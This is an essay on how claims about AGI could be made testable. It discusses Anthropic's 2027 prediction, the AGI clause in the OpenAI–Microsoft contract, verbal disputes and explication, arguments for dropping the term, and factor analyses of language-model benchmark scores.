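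This prediction has a date and a fairly vivid target, but no test or judge. In late 2025, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, tried to supply them. The post infers that powerful AI could completely or almost completely automate AI research and development, remote scientific research in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. It would regard the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously could not do any of these by the start of July 2027.

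This rule is generous because Anthropic's description implies all three, yet the prediction would not be clearly falsified if AI managed only one. According to the post, automated AI research is the most clearly implied of the three and the easiest to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies. Outsiders might have to wait, because a company may not release its best system quickly.

Anthropic had given no probability either. "We expect" suggests more than 50 percent, but other statements by the company and Amodei sound less confident. Redwood's author assumed Anthropic meant about 50 percent and put the real chance at about 6 percent. Someone who initially gives the two forecasts equal credence can work out in advance how far the result should change their view. If the prediction fails, the Bayes factor in favour of Anthropic's forecast is 0.5/0.94, or about 0.53, and their confidence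 in that forecast should fall from 50 to 35 percent. If it comes true, the factor is 0.5/0.06, or about 8.3, and their confidence should rise to 89 percent. Success would therefore raise confidence in Anthropic's forecast much more than failure would lower it, as is normal for a bold forecast.

To avoid waiting until 2027, Redwood worked backwards to earlier milestones by compressing the timetable of *AI 2027*, a well-known fictional scenario of rapid progress, to 60 percent of its length. The milestones are Redwood's guesses at what Anthropic should have expected, since Anthropic had published none.

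| Date | What AI should be able to do inside an AI company |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Complete most engineering tasks that take a person a day; research engineers work 1.8 times as fast |
| June 2026 | Complete most tasks that take two weeks; engineers work almost 3 times as fast |
| September 2026 | Complete most tasks that take many months; engineers work about 5 times as fast |
| December 2026 | Do all or virtually all research engineering |
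| February 2027 | Do all or virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Meet the full description of powerful AI |

In early December 2026 the prediction is still open, but progress seems to be behind its timetable. Public models often manage tasks that take a day or more, which roughly matches the March milestone. The September milestone, tasks that take many months, would be much harder to reach. In October, two leading models also failed to match a recent training method devised by humans that they had never seen, which suggests that they are not about to take over AI research. Redwood's author had expected AI in early 2027 to succeed more often than not on a full day's work and to make research engineering about twice as fast. The public evidence fits that forecast better, although it cannot rule out a stronger unreleased system. Anthropic's prediction has its strongest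 support in mathematics, but that is only one of the disciplines on the list.

In January 2026 Amodei expected Nobel-level performance in several fields within one to two years, which means by January 2028 at the latest. "Several fields" is less than the "most disciplines" of the original forecast. If powerful AI has not appeared by July 2027, supporters of the original forecast should admit that it was wrong, as Redwood asked them to, rather than judge Anthropic by the newer one. They should do so even if the newer forecast comes true six months later.

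An exact measure can be misleading too. Amodei had also forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code by about September 2025. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, lists this as a miss. Redwood Research mostly agrees but calls the situation complicated and thinks the measure was poor to begin with. AI was probably already writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, but they estimated that it made them only 20 to 40 percent more productive, so a company could reach 90 percent without getting much more done.

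### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft began their partnership in 2019 with a contract under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), an item in The Verge, quotes the contract, which became public during a court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The 36-page contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter.

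A contract needs a target that is easier to measure than "most economically valuable work". Willison (2026) describes one such target in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, under a 2023 agreement OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

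Accountants can check a profit figure, but it doesn't measure general intelligence. A narrow system could reach it by selling advertising extremely well, and a brilliant system might never reach it in a competitive market. The figure is also less exact than it looks, because somebody would have to judge whether a system was able to earn money it had not yet earned.

Another problem was that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reports this, and says Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI might do so prematurely. Under a new agreement in October 2025, as OpenAI (2025) described it, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights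 to models and products would now last until 2032, whether or not AGI had arrived.

The announcement did not name the experts or explain how they would decide. As The Decoder pointed out, Altman had said that August that AGI was "not a super useful term", but large payments still depended on it. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged.

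Two months later the companies replaced most of this with dates. Under the terms OpenAI announced on 27 April, which Microsoft (2026) published in the same words, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Neither company mentioned AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause was no longer in effect, and other reporters read it the same way. This is an inference, though a strong one, since there seems to be little left that a declaration of AGI would change.

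In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, and the panel's confirmation would have ended the payments to Microsoft. OpenAI would therefore have had a financial reason to declare AGI, and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. By September, no payments depended on Brockman's remark, and no panel had to check it.

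The companies, which had ample lawyers and money, seem to have decided that a fixed date was worth more to both of them than a good definition of AGI. That was probably the right choice for a commercial contract, because an investor wants to know how long the payments will last. But a fixed date doesn't help anyone tell whether AGI has arrived.

### Exact rules and broad ones

These cases suggest a trade-off between exact and broad rules. An exact rule limits what a biased judge can do, but whoever writes it has to guess years ahead which measurements will still be meaningful. Aguirre chose a contest that stopped and an exam that models would soon see in their training data. OpenAI and Microsoft chose profits, and Amodei chose lines of code. A broad rule stays closer to what people care about, but it leads them to argue about the judge instead of the machine. A market called *Will we reach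 "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to settle on whether "industry experts" agreed it had happened. One trader objected that such experts are biased and said the author should define the conditions instead.

Postponing the choice of target is worse, because forecasters can then make it after seeing the result. The Decoder reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and will define what that means when the time comes.

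The Marcus–Brundage bet handles the trade-off best. Its tasks are specific enough that a chess program could not pass, and its terms include what the bet is meant to capture, which the judges can use when the wording doesn't settle a case. Its weakness is that so much depends on judges who have yet to be named. It would have been better to agree on them at the start, before anyone could guess how a particular judge would rule on a particular model.

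### How a question could test "alone"

None of the four says anything about how the system must be built, beyond a few limits on its structure or cost.

| Attempt | Target | Deadline | Judge | Allowed recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Four tests | 2200 | Metaculus | Any single system |
| Marcus–Brundage bet | Eight of ten tasks | End of 2027 | A panel that both sides accept | Any, with limited tailoring |
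| Anthropic's prediction | Nobel-level work in most disciplines | Early 2027; July 2027 in Redwood's version | None | Any |
| OpenAI–Microsoft clause | Most valuable work; later, $100 billion in profits | None | OpenAI; later, an expert panel | Any |

The bet is a good test of whether AI will become general, but it doesn't test whether scaling alone will make it so. Brundage would win whether the successful systems were larger versions of those of 2024 or depended on an idea that nobody had in 2024.

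To test that, a question has to fix the recipe and resolve as "yes" only if size made the difference. Suppose a developer deposits a complete recipe with an independent institute on 1 January 2027, including the harness and a list of permitted repairs. The question could read: "If someone trains a model with this recipe and 10²⁸ operations before 2031, will it do at least eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks, given that a model trained with the same recipe and 10²⁶ operations did fewer than eight?" Three judges, named at the start, would test both models without knowing which was which. If the larger model failed, the question would resolve as "no". If nobody trained the larger model, or if the smaller one had already passed, the question would be void.

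This is a conditional forecast, because it counts only if somebody carries out the training run. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking how a Democratic election victory would affect the chances of a stock market crash. A well-known problem with conditional forecasts is that the condition may be met only when success already looks more likely. Suppose small experiments with the old recipe have a 20 percent chance of looking promising. If they do, the large model has a 50 percent chance of passing, and otherwise only 5 percent. If a company pays for the large run only after promising experiments, the runs that happen will have a 50 percent chance of success. A run that goes ahead regardless has a chance of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14 percent. Forecasters who answer the conditional question correctly will say 50 percent, and readers may mistake this for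 the answer about scaling.

Sponsors could remove the problem by depositing several recipes, choosing one at random and committing to train it regardless of early results. At 10²⁸ operations this would be extremely expensive, so it makes sense to begin with smaller models and easier tasks, where failure would cost less.

A second question would keep the same tasks, judges, deadline and compute limit but allow any recipe. Comparing the two forecasts would be useful even before anyone trained a model. If forecasters gave a 60 percent chance of success with any recipe and 15 percent with the old one, the gap would show how much they expected from new ideas. Supporters of scaling alone should expect a small gap and critics a large one, so each side would have to quantify what it means by "alone".

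Few people would volunteer to forecast dozens of such narrow questions. AI systems might be used instead, since Alexander reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But he lists conditional forecasting among the abilities they have not yet demonstrated.

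## When a claim is dissolved instead of answered

Anyone who writes a forecasting question about AGI replaces a loose question with an exact one. Alan Turing did the same in *Computing machinery and intelligence* (1950). He started with "Can machines think?" and saw that he would first have to define "machine" and "think". If the definitions followed ordinary usage, he argued, a Gallup poll would be the way to find out whether machines can think, which was absurd. He replaced the question with his imitation game, and later in the paper called the original "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

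He also made two forecasts for about the year 2000. One was that a computer would play the game so well that, after five minutes of questions, an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it correctly. No computer managed that by 2000. GPT-4.5 did so easily in 2025, when judges got it right in only 27 percent of its rounds. (Even ELIZA, from the 1960s, came fairly close, since the same judges caught it 77 percent of the time.)

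Turing's other forecast was that words and educated opinion would change so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This was also too early. When Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter concluded that chess did not require thought, rather than that the machine could think. Today chatbots display the word "thinking" while they work, and hardly anyone objects. This is hard to interpret because Turing combined two changes. People who once believed that machines could not think may now believe that they can, or only the use of the word may have changed. In the second case, nobody has learned anything about minds, and "thinking" on a screen may mean about as much as "sleeping" does for a laptop.

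### No answer as worded

A dissolved claim has no answer as worded, because the dispute is only about what its words mean. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers takes his first example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Once people see that the answer depends on which meaning they use, they have nothing left to argue about.

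A false claim, unlike a dissolved one, has an answer. "Deep Blue was AGI" is false under any serious definition. An undetermined claim also has an answer, even if nobody will ever find it. Chalmers mentions the question of whether the number of odd digits in the first 10¹⁰⁰ digits of pi is odd or even. No computer could go through that many digits, and nothing depends on the result, but everyone means the same thing by the question.

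Vagueness alone doesn't dissolve a claim either, since a vague word like "tall" still has clear cases. Problems arise when people insist on a yes or no for a borderline case, or use one word for conflicting standards, as they did with GPT-6 Astra.

Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that calling a dispute merely verbal declares it over, so the charge needs good grounds. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that the charge carries a heavy burden of proof in philosophy, because philosophers usually choose their words with care. The burden is surely lighter when a chief executive posts that AGI has arrived without defining it.

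### Replacing a loose word with an exact one

In the same year as Turing's paper, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described this kind of replacement in general terms in *Logical Foundations of Probability*. He called it explication and gave four criteria for judging the new concept. It should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses, and it should have exact rules. It should be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state many general laws. And it should be as simple as the other criteria allow. Carnap's example was "fish". People used to count whales as fish, but zoologists left them out because the remaining animals have far more in common, so more general statements are true of all of them.

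By these criteria, the $100 billion profit figure that OpenAI and Microsoft once used is simple and fairly exact, but it has little to do with what anyone means by intelligence. The ten human abilities that Hendrycks and his colleagues chose are much closer to the ordinary idea. For every definition of AGI, fruitfulness is the criterion that still needs the most evidence. Somebody would have to show that systems which meet the definition are also alike in other ways that matter, for example that they can all learn an unfamiliar job.

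The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to a man who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. Turing's game is open to the same complaint, since a person who asks whether a machine has thoughts learns only whether it fooled a judge. Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, which is useful for many jobs, but a specialised tool does one of them far better.

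Whether a substitute question is good enough depends on what someone wanted to know. A definition of general intelligence based on paid work would give a useful answer to a translator wondering whether to retrain as an electrician, but not to a philosopher wondering whether the machine has an inner life.

### Banning the word

Chalmers offers a test that needs no definitions. The two sides stop using the disputed word and its close synonyms, then look for a sentence they still disagree about. If they find one that was part of the original dispute, the dispute was at least partly about the world. If they can't find one, it was almost certainly about what the word means.

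Suppose an employer says that Astra is AGI and a psychologist says that it isn't. They agree to stop using the terms "AGI", "general intelligence" and "human-level", and find that they still disagree about whether Astra could keep the firm's accounts for a month without supervision. The employer thinks it could, and the psychologist thinks it would do the job badly. This disagreement is factual, and a month's trial would do much to settle it.

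Chalmers adds a check on whether the new disagreement is part of the old one. If it is, then once the two people agree on whether Astra can keep the accounts, they should also agree on whether it is AGI. But the psychologist might accept that Astra can keep the accounts and still refuse to call it AGI, because it forgets what it has learned when a session ends. The employer knows this and doesn't mind. In that case, they had a real disagreement about bookkeeping, but their disagreement about AGI was verbal.

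Whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is arguing. Chalmers stresses that one pair of people can have a factual dispute about a sentence while another pair has a verbal dispute about the same sentence. People can also agree only in words. A supporter of scaling and a critic may both say that AGI is five years away, when one means reliable office software and the other means a machine with feelings.

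When each side has its own definition, Chalmers suggests numbering the meanings. A system could be called AGI₁ if it outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and AGI₂ if it can acquire any skill as efficiently as a person can. The employer and the psychologist can then ask whether a system could be AGI₁ without being AGI₂, which is a much better question than the one they started with. It is like asking whether an employee who forgot every evening what he had learned that day, apart from his notes, could do most jobs better than other people.

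In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd describes a substantive disagreement that remains even if the word "AGI" is banned. One standard for AGI is that you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, which Todd thinks today's systems clearly don't meet. A common response is that these systems already have the raw intelligence and only need the right scaffolding (much the same thing as a harness), but Todd thinks some of the gaps are in raw skills. Engineers could make progress on this disagreement by building better harnesses and seeing which gaps remain.

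The test has one known exception, which is when a word is too basic to explain in other terms. If a language's only moral word were "good", banning it would leave people unable to state real moral disagreements. "AGI" is not that basic, because people can explain it in terms of work, skills and tests. "Conscious" might be, so someone who thinks AGI has to be conscious could be unable to state a real disagreement if that word were banned too.

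The second word to ban from the scaling claim is "alone". Suppose a model succeeds with a newly invented form of memory. Without the word "alone", two people may still disagree about whether the model would have succeeded with the old memory, which is a question of fact. But if they agree that the new memory was necessary and disagree only about whether it was a "fundamental" idea or a piece of engineering, no training run can settle the dispute.

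### What remains when nobody mentions AGI

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) ran something close to Chalmers's test, though that was not their aim. In August 2026 they put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 employees of Anthropic, which published the study. According to a summary in Korean, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the capability questions named eight tasks, from everyday email to a Nobel-level discovery. People said when they expected AI to be able to do each task as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anybody used it for that.

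The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about the future. Ninety-one percent of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers.

A large disagreement therefore remains even when nobody has to define AGI. It doesn't seem to come from different theories of the labour market, because in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. In Anthropic's economic model, the median adult's answers implied that the American economy would grow by 5.4 percent in 2030 and the median employee's implied 17.1 percent, so actual growth that year will show which was closer.

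Some of the gap may still come from how people interpret the questions. "Nobel-level" is a loose term, and one person may think of a useful new drug while another thinks of relativity. The question about people's own work is more precise, but a programmer and a roofer can give very different answers while agreeing about everything AI can do. Between 12 and 21 percent of the public, depending on the question, chose "don't know", an option the staff didn't have. The researchers left those answers out.

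The polling firm Morning Consult repeated the survey of the public in late September, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39 to 44 percent. Astra had come out between the two surveys, though a single five-point shift could have other causes.

### Planets, life and heat

Scientists have dealt with disputed words in different ways. In 2005 astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, which lies beyond Neptune and seemed slightly larger than Pluto, so it was hard to call Pluto a planet but not Eris. In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet in our solar system must orbit the Sun, have enough gravity to make itself nearly round, and have cleared its neighbourhood of other bodies. Pluto shares its region with many other icy objects, so it failed the last condition.

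The vote did not change what anybody believed about Pluto's size, orbit or composition. Chalmers uses the case to illustrate his test, because without the word "planet" it is hard to find anything the two sides disagreed about. They can still argue, but mostly about how to use words, such as whether astronomers should respect tradition. The union could settle the matter by defining the word because most astronomers accept its authority over names. No body has that authority over the term "AGI", and the companies that could afford to set one up would also benefit from its verdicts.

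Vitalism was the view that living things depend on a special principle that physics and chemistry cannot supply. Vitalists had evidence for it. In 1891 the German biologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a complete, smaller larva instead of half of one. He came to think that no machine could do this, since half a machine does not rebuild itself into a whole one. No single experiment refuted him. Biologists gradually explained heredity, metabolism and development until there was nothing left for a vital principle to explain. They still have no agreed definition of life, and virologists study viruses without deciding whether they are alive.

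Temperature began as a vague idea and became an exact quantity, a history Hasok Chang tells in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). People first judged hot and cold by feel, but the same lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. Thermometers seemed better. However, to check that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, a physicist would need to know the true temperature, and for that he would already need a thermometer he could trust.

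In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when he varied how he made them. Mercury thermometers made from different sorts of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed much better, even when he changed the density of the air, so he relied on those. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature without reference to any particular substance. By that time physicists could use the new concept to correct the sensations of hot and cold they had started from.

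In 1750 nobody could have told from the words alone that "hot" would lead to a measurable quantity and "alive" would not. It depended on what the world was like and on how much work people put in. The same is true of general intelligence. Current measures of it disagree badly. GPT-5's marks on the ten human abilities are uneven, and Astra has two very different scores on ARC Prize's games. Regnault's mercury thermometers disagreed too, and he didn't conclude that there was no such thing as temperature, so disagreement alone doesn't justify a pessimist's comparison to vitalism.

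### The case for dropping the term

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* (2026) that AGI was once a useful idea. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related meanings. Twenty years ago every real system was far from meeting any of the definitions, so people could talk about AGI without saying which one they meant. She thinks the best systems now meet some definitions and fall well short of others. Because AI has improved unevenly, and is superhuman at some things and poor at others, many years could separate the first definition it meets from the last.

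Toner recommends naming the specific change you mean. Her examples include fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, and AI that is conscious. A reader commenting on *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, as reposted on the forum LessWrong, points out that specific terms also make it easier to show that a theory is false.

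Majumdar (2026) makes the case mathematically in *The Relativity of AGI*, arguing that anyone claiming AGI has to specify a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to measure success, and how much compute, time and other resources the system may use. Without these, the claim is "not false but undefined". Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can reverse the verdict. Suppose a system has to succeed 95 percent of the time, and it succeeds on 99 percent of familiar tasks and no unfamiliar ones. If 4 percent of tasks are unfamiliar, it succeeds 95.04 percent of the time and passes. If 5 percent are unfamiliar, the same system succeeds 94.05 percent of the time and fails.

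Another of his theorems is that no computable procedure can correctly certify AGI in every case. This is less serious than it sounds, because examiners have always worked with samples and accepted some mistakes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that a perfect definition of AGI would not help much. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone at the Manhattan Project could tell whether a bomb had gone off, and its use had immediate consequences. They expect neither to be true of AGI, because businesses take decades to reorganise around a new technology.

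Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI by what each one is based on, and find a fatal flaw in every type. Definitions based on economic impact, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, depend on the world as much as on the machine. For instance, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on patients. Definitions based on what goes on inside a system are very hard to check, and those based on test scores encourage developers to train for the test. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could recognise AGI only after seeing what it did to the economy.

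Much of this depends on their forecast that change will be slow, which they accept could be wrong. If AI began to improve itself quickly, there would be a threshold worth watching for. But they say definitions of AGI would not identify that threshold, since a system could be AGI and still be far from improving itself, or could improve itself without being AGI.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, are more concerned with how the term affects science. They argue that it creates an illusion of consensus, because researchers who use the same term appear to share a goal. It also leads to claims that nobody can refute, because people can fit almost any experiment to a vague goal afterwards. They want researchers to pursue several specific goals instead. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, go further and call AGI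 a vague signifier that helps technology companies attract investment and public money while avoiding accountability.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat disagreement about the term AGI as a sign of conflicting values, which complicates the idea of dissolving it. A person who defines AGI by paid work and one who defines it by learning may well want to build different things. If they stopped using the word, they would still disagree about what is worth building, and they might see their disagreement more clearly.

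### What defenders of the term can say

One reply is that a relative claim can still be meaningful. A passenger asleep on a train is stationary relative to the carriage and moving at 200 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Her speed is undefined until somebody picks a frame of reference, but speed is still a meaningful concept. Majumdar's theorems fit this reply at least as well as they fit the case for giving up the term "AGI". In his framework, a claim to AGI that states its tasks, measure of success and resources is either true or false. People talking about a train's speed rarely have to name the frame because everyone assumes the track, whereas people talking about AGI assume different tasks, measures and resources without noticing.

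A commenter on *AGI is Here* defends the term "AGI" by arguing that some definitions are simply wrong, because people introduced the term as a contrast with narrow AI, which does some things as well as a person but not others. This does exclude a few definitions, such as the profit figure. But if AGI means only AI that isn't narrow, it may have arrived some time ago. Toner thinks ChatGPT was already general in a meaningful way in 2022. The scaling claim would then have come true before most people had heard of it, which is not what its supporters or critics were arguing about.

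The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared the situation to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. A driver leaving New York doesn't need to know exactly where it begins, because "west" is good enough for days. Questions about which towns count as the Bay Area multiply because the driver is nearly there. On this view, the quarrels over Astra are a sign of progress.

Irving's picture is almost the same as Toner's. Both think that borders start to matter when one gets close, but they differ over whether the name is still worth using by then. Irving's Bay Area comparison works well if the disputed towns are close together, so that a driver who reaches one will soon have passed them all. The disputed borders of AGI may be much further apart. The academics who wrote in *Nature* think we have already crossed, while AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2116 for the full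 automation of labour. That survey is old by the standards of the field, and the gap has probably narrowed. But if the possible borders are still far apart, saying that AGI is near conveys little.

Dropping the term too quickly would also create a practical problem. Milan notes in *AGI considered harmful* that everyone now says AGI is poorly specified and then discusses when it will arrive. Companies have raised money on predicted arrival dates, and critics have built reputations on denying them. If everyone retired the word just as the forecasts came due, people on both sides could avoid admitting they were wrong. Forecasters who stated a test should still be judged by that test, whatever term is used. Those who gave a date without ever saying what they meant by AGI should not get credit for a success, however impressive the machines turn out to be.

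## Which observations would tell the verdicts apart

Whether one term can cover all the definitions of AGI depends partly on whether different abilities improve together, which researchers can measure. If models that are better at mathematics are also better at law, vision and running a shop, "general intelligence" may name a single quantity, and a system that meets one definition may soon meet the others. If these abilities improve separately, a model could meet one definition years before another, and the verdict on the scaling claim would depend on which definition is used.

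### What a set of tests measures

Psychologists have a similar problem with traits they cannot measure directly, such as openness to experience. They call such a trait a construct, and a test has construct validity if its scores reflect the construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes two signs of construct validity. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should rise and fall together across models, and they should agree more closely with each other than with scores on a history quiz. If they agree just as closely with the history scores, the benchmarks may still measure something real, but the scores don't show that it is mathematical ability in particular.

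Factor analysis tries to explain such patterns with a few hidden quantities, called factors. It treats each test score as a weighted sum of the factors plus an error specific to that test. Suppose many models take five tests, and the correlation between every pair of tests is 0.7 (1 means the scores fall on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relation). The best single summary of the scores captures 76 percent of the variation, because (1 + 4 × 0.7)/5 = 0.76. With five unrelated tests it would still capture 20 percent, so the percentage means little without the number of tests.

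Charles Spearman found in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the leading factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in human test scores. Psychologists still disagree about what this factor is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that tests would correlate even without such an energy if each one drew on many small abilities and shared some of them with other tests.

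### One large factor, with complications

Language models show the same pattern. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues analysed 77 models on seven benchmarks, and the leading component captured about 80 percent of the variation. The same year, Ilić and Gignac cut a set of 3,862 models from a public leaderboard to 591, mainly to remove near-duplicates, and found a general factor that accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation. Kearns recounts that Ilić and Gignac also tried to sort the tests into separate abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which Hendrycks and his colleagues later used to define AGI, but could not get an acceptable fit. This suggests that the abilities may not divide up in models as they do in people, though it doesn't make the ten abilities a bad definition of AGI.

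Newer results are mostly similar. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 between those in different categories. The small difference means the tests do not separate specific abilities very well.

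Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a broader set of tests and found that the leading component captured only about half the variation. A weaker second component favoured models that were good at using computers but bad at vision and advanced mathematics, a pattern that the author's colleague identified as Claude's.

The largest study, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), covers more than 4,000 open models and six benchmarks. It separates a general factor in the scores from what is specific to each benchmark. The general factor rose reliably with model size, which is good evidence for a modest version of the scaling claim. Beyond that, larger models made an extra gain on a test of broad knowledge, but almost no gain in the part of the score specific to following instructions, which depended on how developers had tuned the model. Models therefore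 become more capable with scale on average, but not necessarily at every skill.

These results depend on which tests researchers include. A 2023 study of 29 models found three factors instead of one. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to test sets that do not cover most aspects of intelligence, coverage that psychologists took decades to achieve in tests for people.

### Why scores might rise together

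Newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, which could by itself produce a general factor. Krakauer checked this with 19 models and five benchmarks. The leading component captured 90 percent of the variation in scores, and 77 percent after he removed the trend over time, so release dates explain only part of the general factor.

Krakauer also compared two periods, using four benchmarks. The leading component captured 92 percent of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, when developers mostly scaled up similar recipes, but 64 percent among four models from the period when reasoning models arrived. Perhaps larger pretraining runs improved all abilities together, while the newer methods improved some more than others. But as he acknowledges, four models are far too few to establish this.

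Kearns argues that the general factor is partly a stand-in for model size. On 19 reasoning tasks, adjusting for size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. In another analysis that included size, two large factors replaced the single dominant one. However, much the same two factors appeared when Kearns rescaled the scores in the same way but left size out, so the rescaling probably explains most of that change. Even if Kearns is right, the result doesn't count against scaling, because its supporters would expect a general factor that follows size.

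Shared training is a more serious objection. Developers train their models on overlapping web text and work towards the same benchmarks. Suppose pupils at rich schools do better at both swimming and Latin. Scores in the two subjects would correlate across schools because rich schools can afford both a pool and a Latin teacher, but swimming lessons wouldn't improve anyone's Latin. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability improves everything, from a "contingent" one, in which developers must work on each ability separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. The Claude pattern is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents without its models becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics.

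An experiment could distinguish the two explanations better than more correlations could. A developer could give a copy of a model much more reinforcement learning on programming alone, then compare it with the original on negotiation, scheduling and medical advice. Large gains on these tasks would favour a single underlying ability. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, considers this one of the main open questions about AGI, and notes that AI companies may already know the answer but have not published it.

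### Clean tasks and messy ones

Even a perfect general factor would not mean that models will meet every definition of AGI at the same time. Suppose four models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on programming and 2, 4, 6 and 8 on managing a shop, and competent people score 50 on both. The correlation is perfect, so one factor explains all the variation, yet the best model is far better than people at programming and far worse at managing a shop. Correlations show whether models rank in the same order across tests, not how far each model is from human level.

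People and models can also fail the same test for different reasons. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a memory test in which the player opens boxes to find a token that never hides in the same box twice. People averaged 0.88 out of 1 from memory on a hard version with pictures, and did almost perfectly overall when they could see a record of earlier moves, so their trouble was remembering. Several models scored near zero even with the record, so they had trouble using information they already had.

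The most important unevenness in 2026 is between clean tasks, which have clear instructions and easily checked results, and messy ones, where someone has to work out what matters and may not learn for months whether a decision was right. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of well-specified tasks from 44 professions, the best models beat experienced professionals about 40 percent of the time in September 2025. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, graders preferred the professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5 percent of the time. The July graders were AI systems, and human graders might have preferred the professional's answer more often.

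Results are lower on longer work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 professional workflows with outcomes that a grader can check. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9 percent of them, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 percent. (OpenAI reported 59.3 percent for Astra on the exam at launch, perhaps with a different version or scoring rule.)

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, which took professionals about 25 hours on average. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent less than eight months later.

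The tasks in AA-Briefcase are messier still. Models have to produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos from thousands of emails, transcripts and other files. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in June that the best model, again Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3 percent of tasks. According to The Decoder, the stronger models satisfied the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources.

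A score of 3 percent understates the models' ability. Like the arithmetic tests that counted only perfect answers, this measure gives no credit for a nearly complete result, so scores can stay low for years and then rise quickly. It would also help to know how often skilled people meet every requirement.

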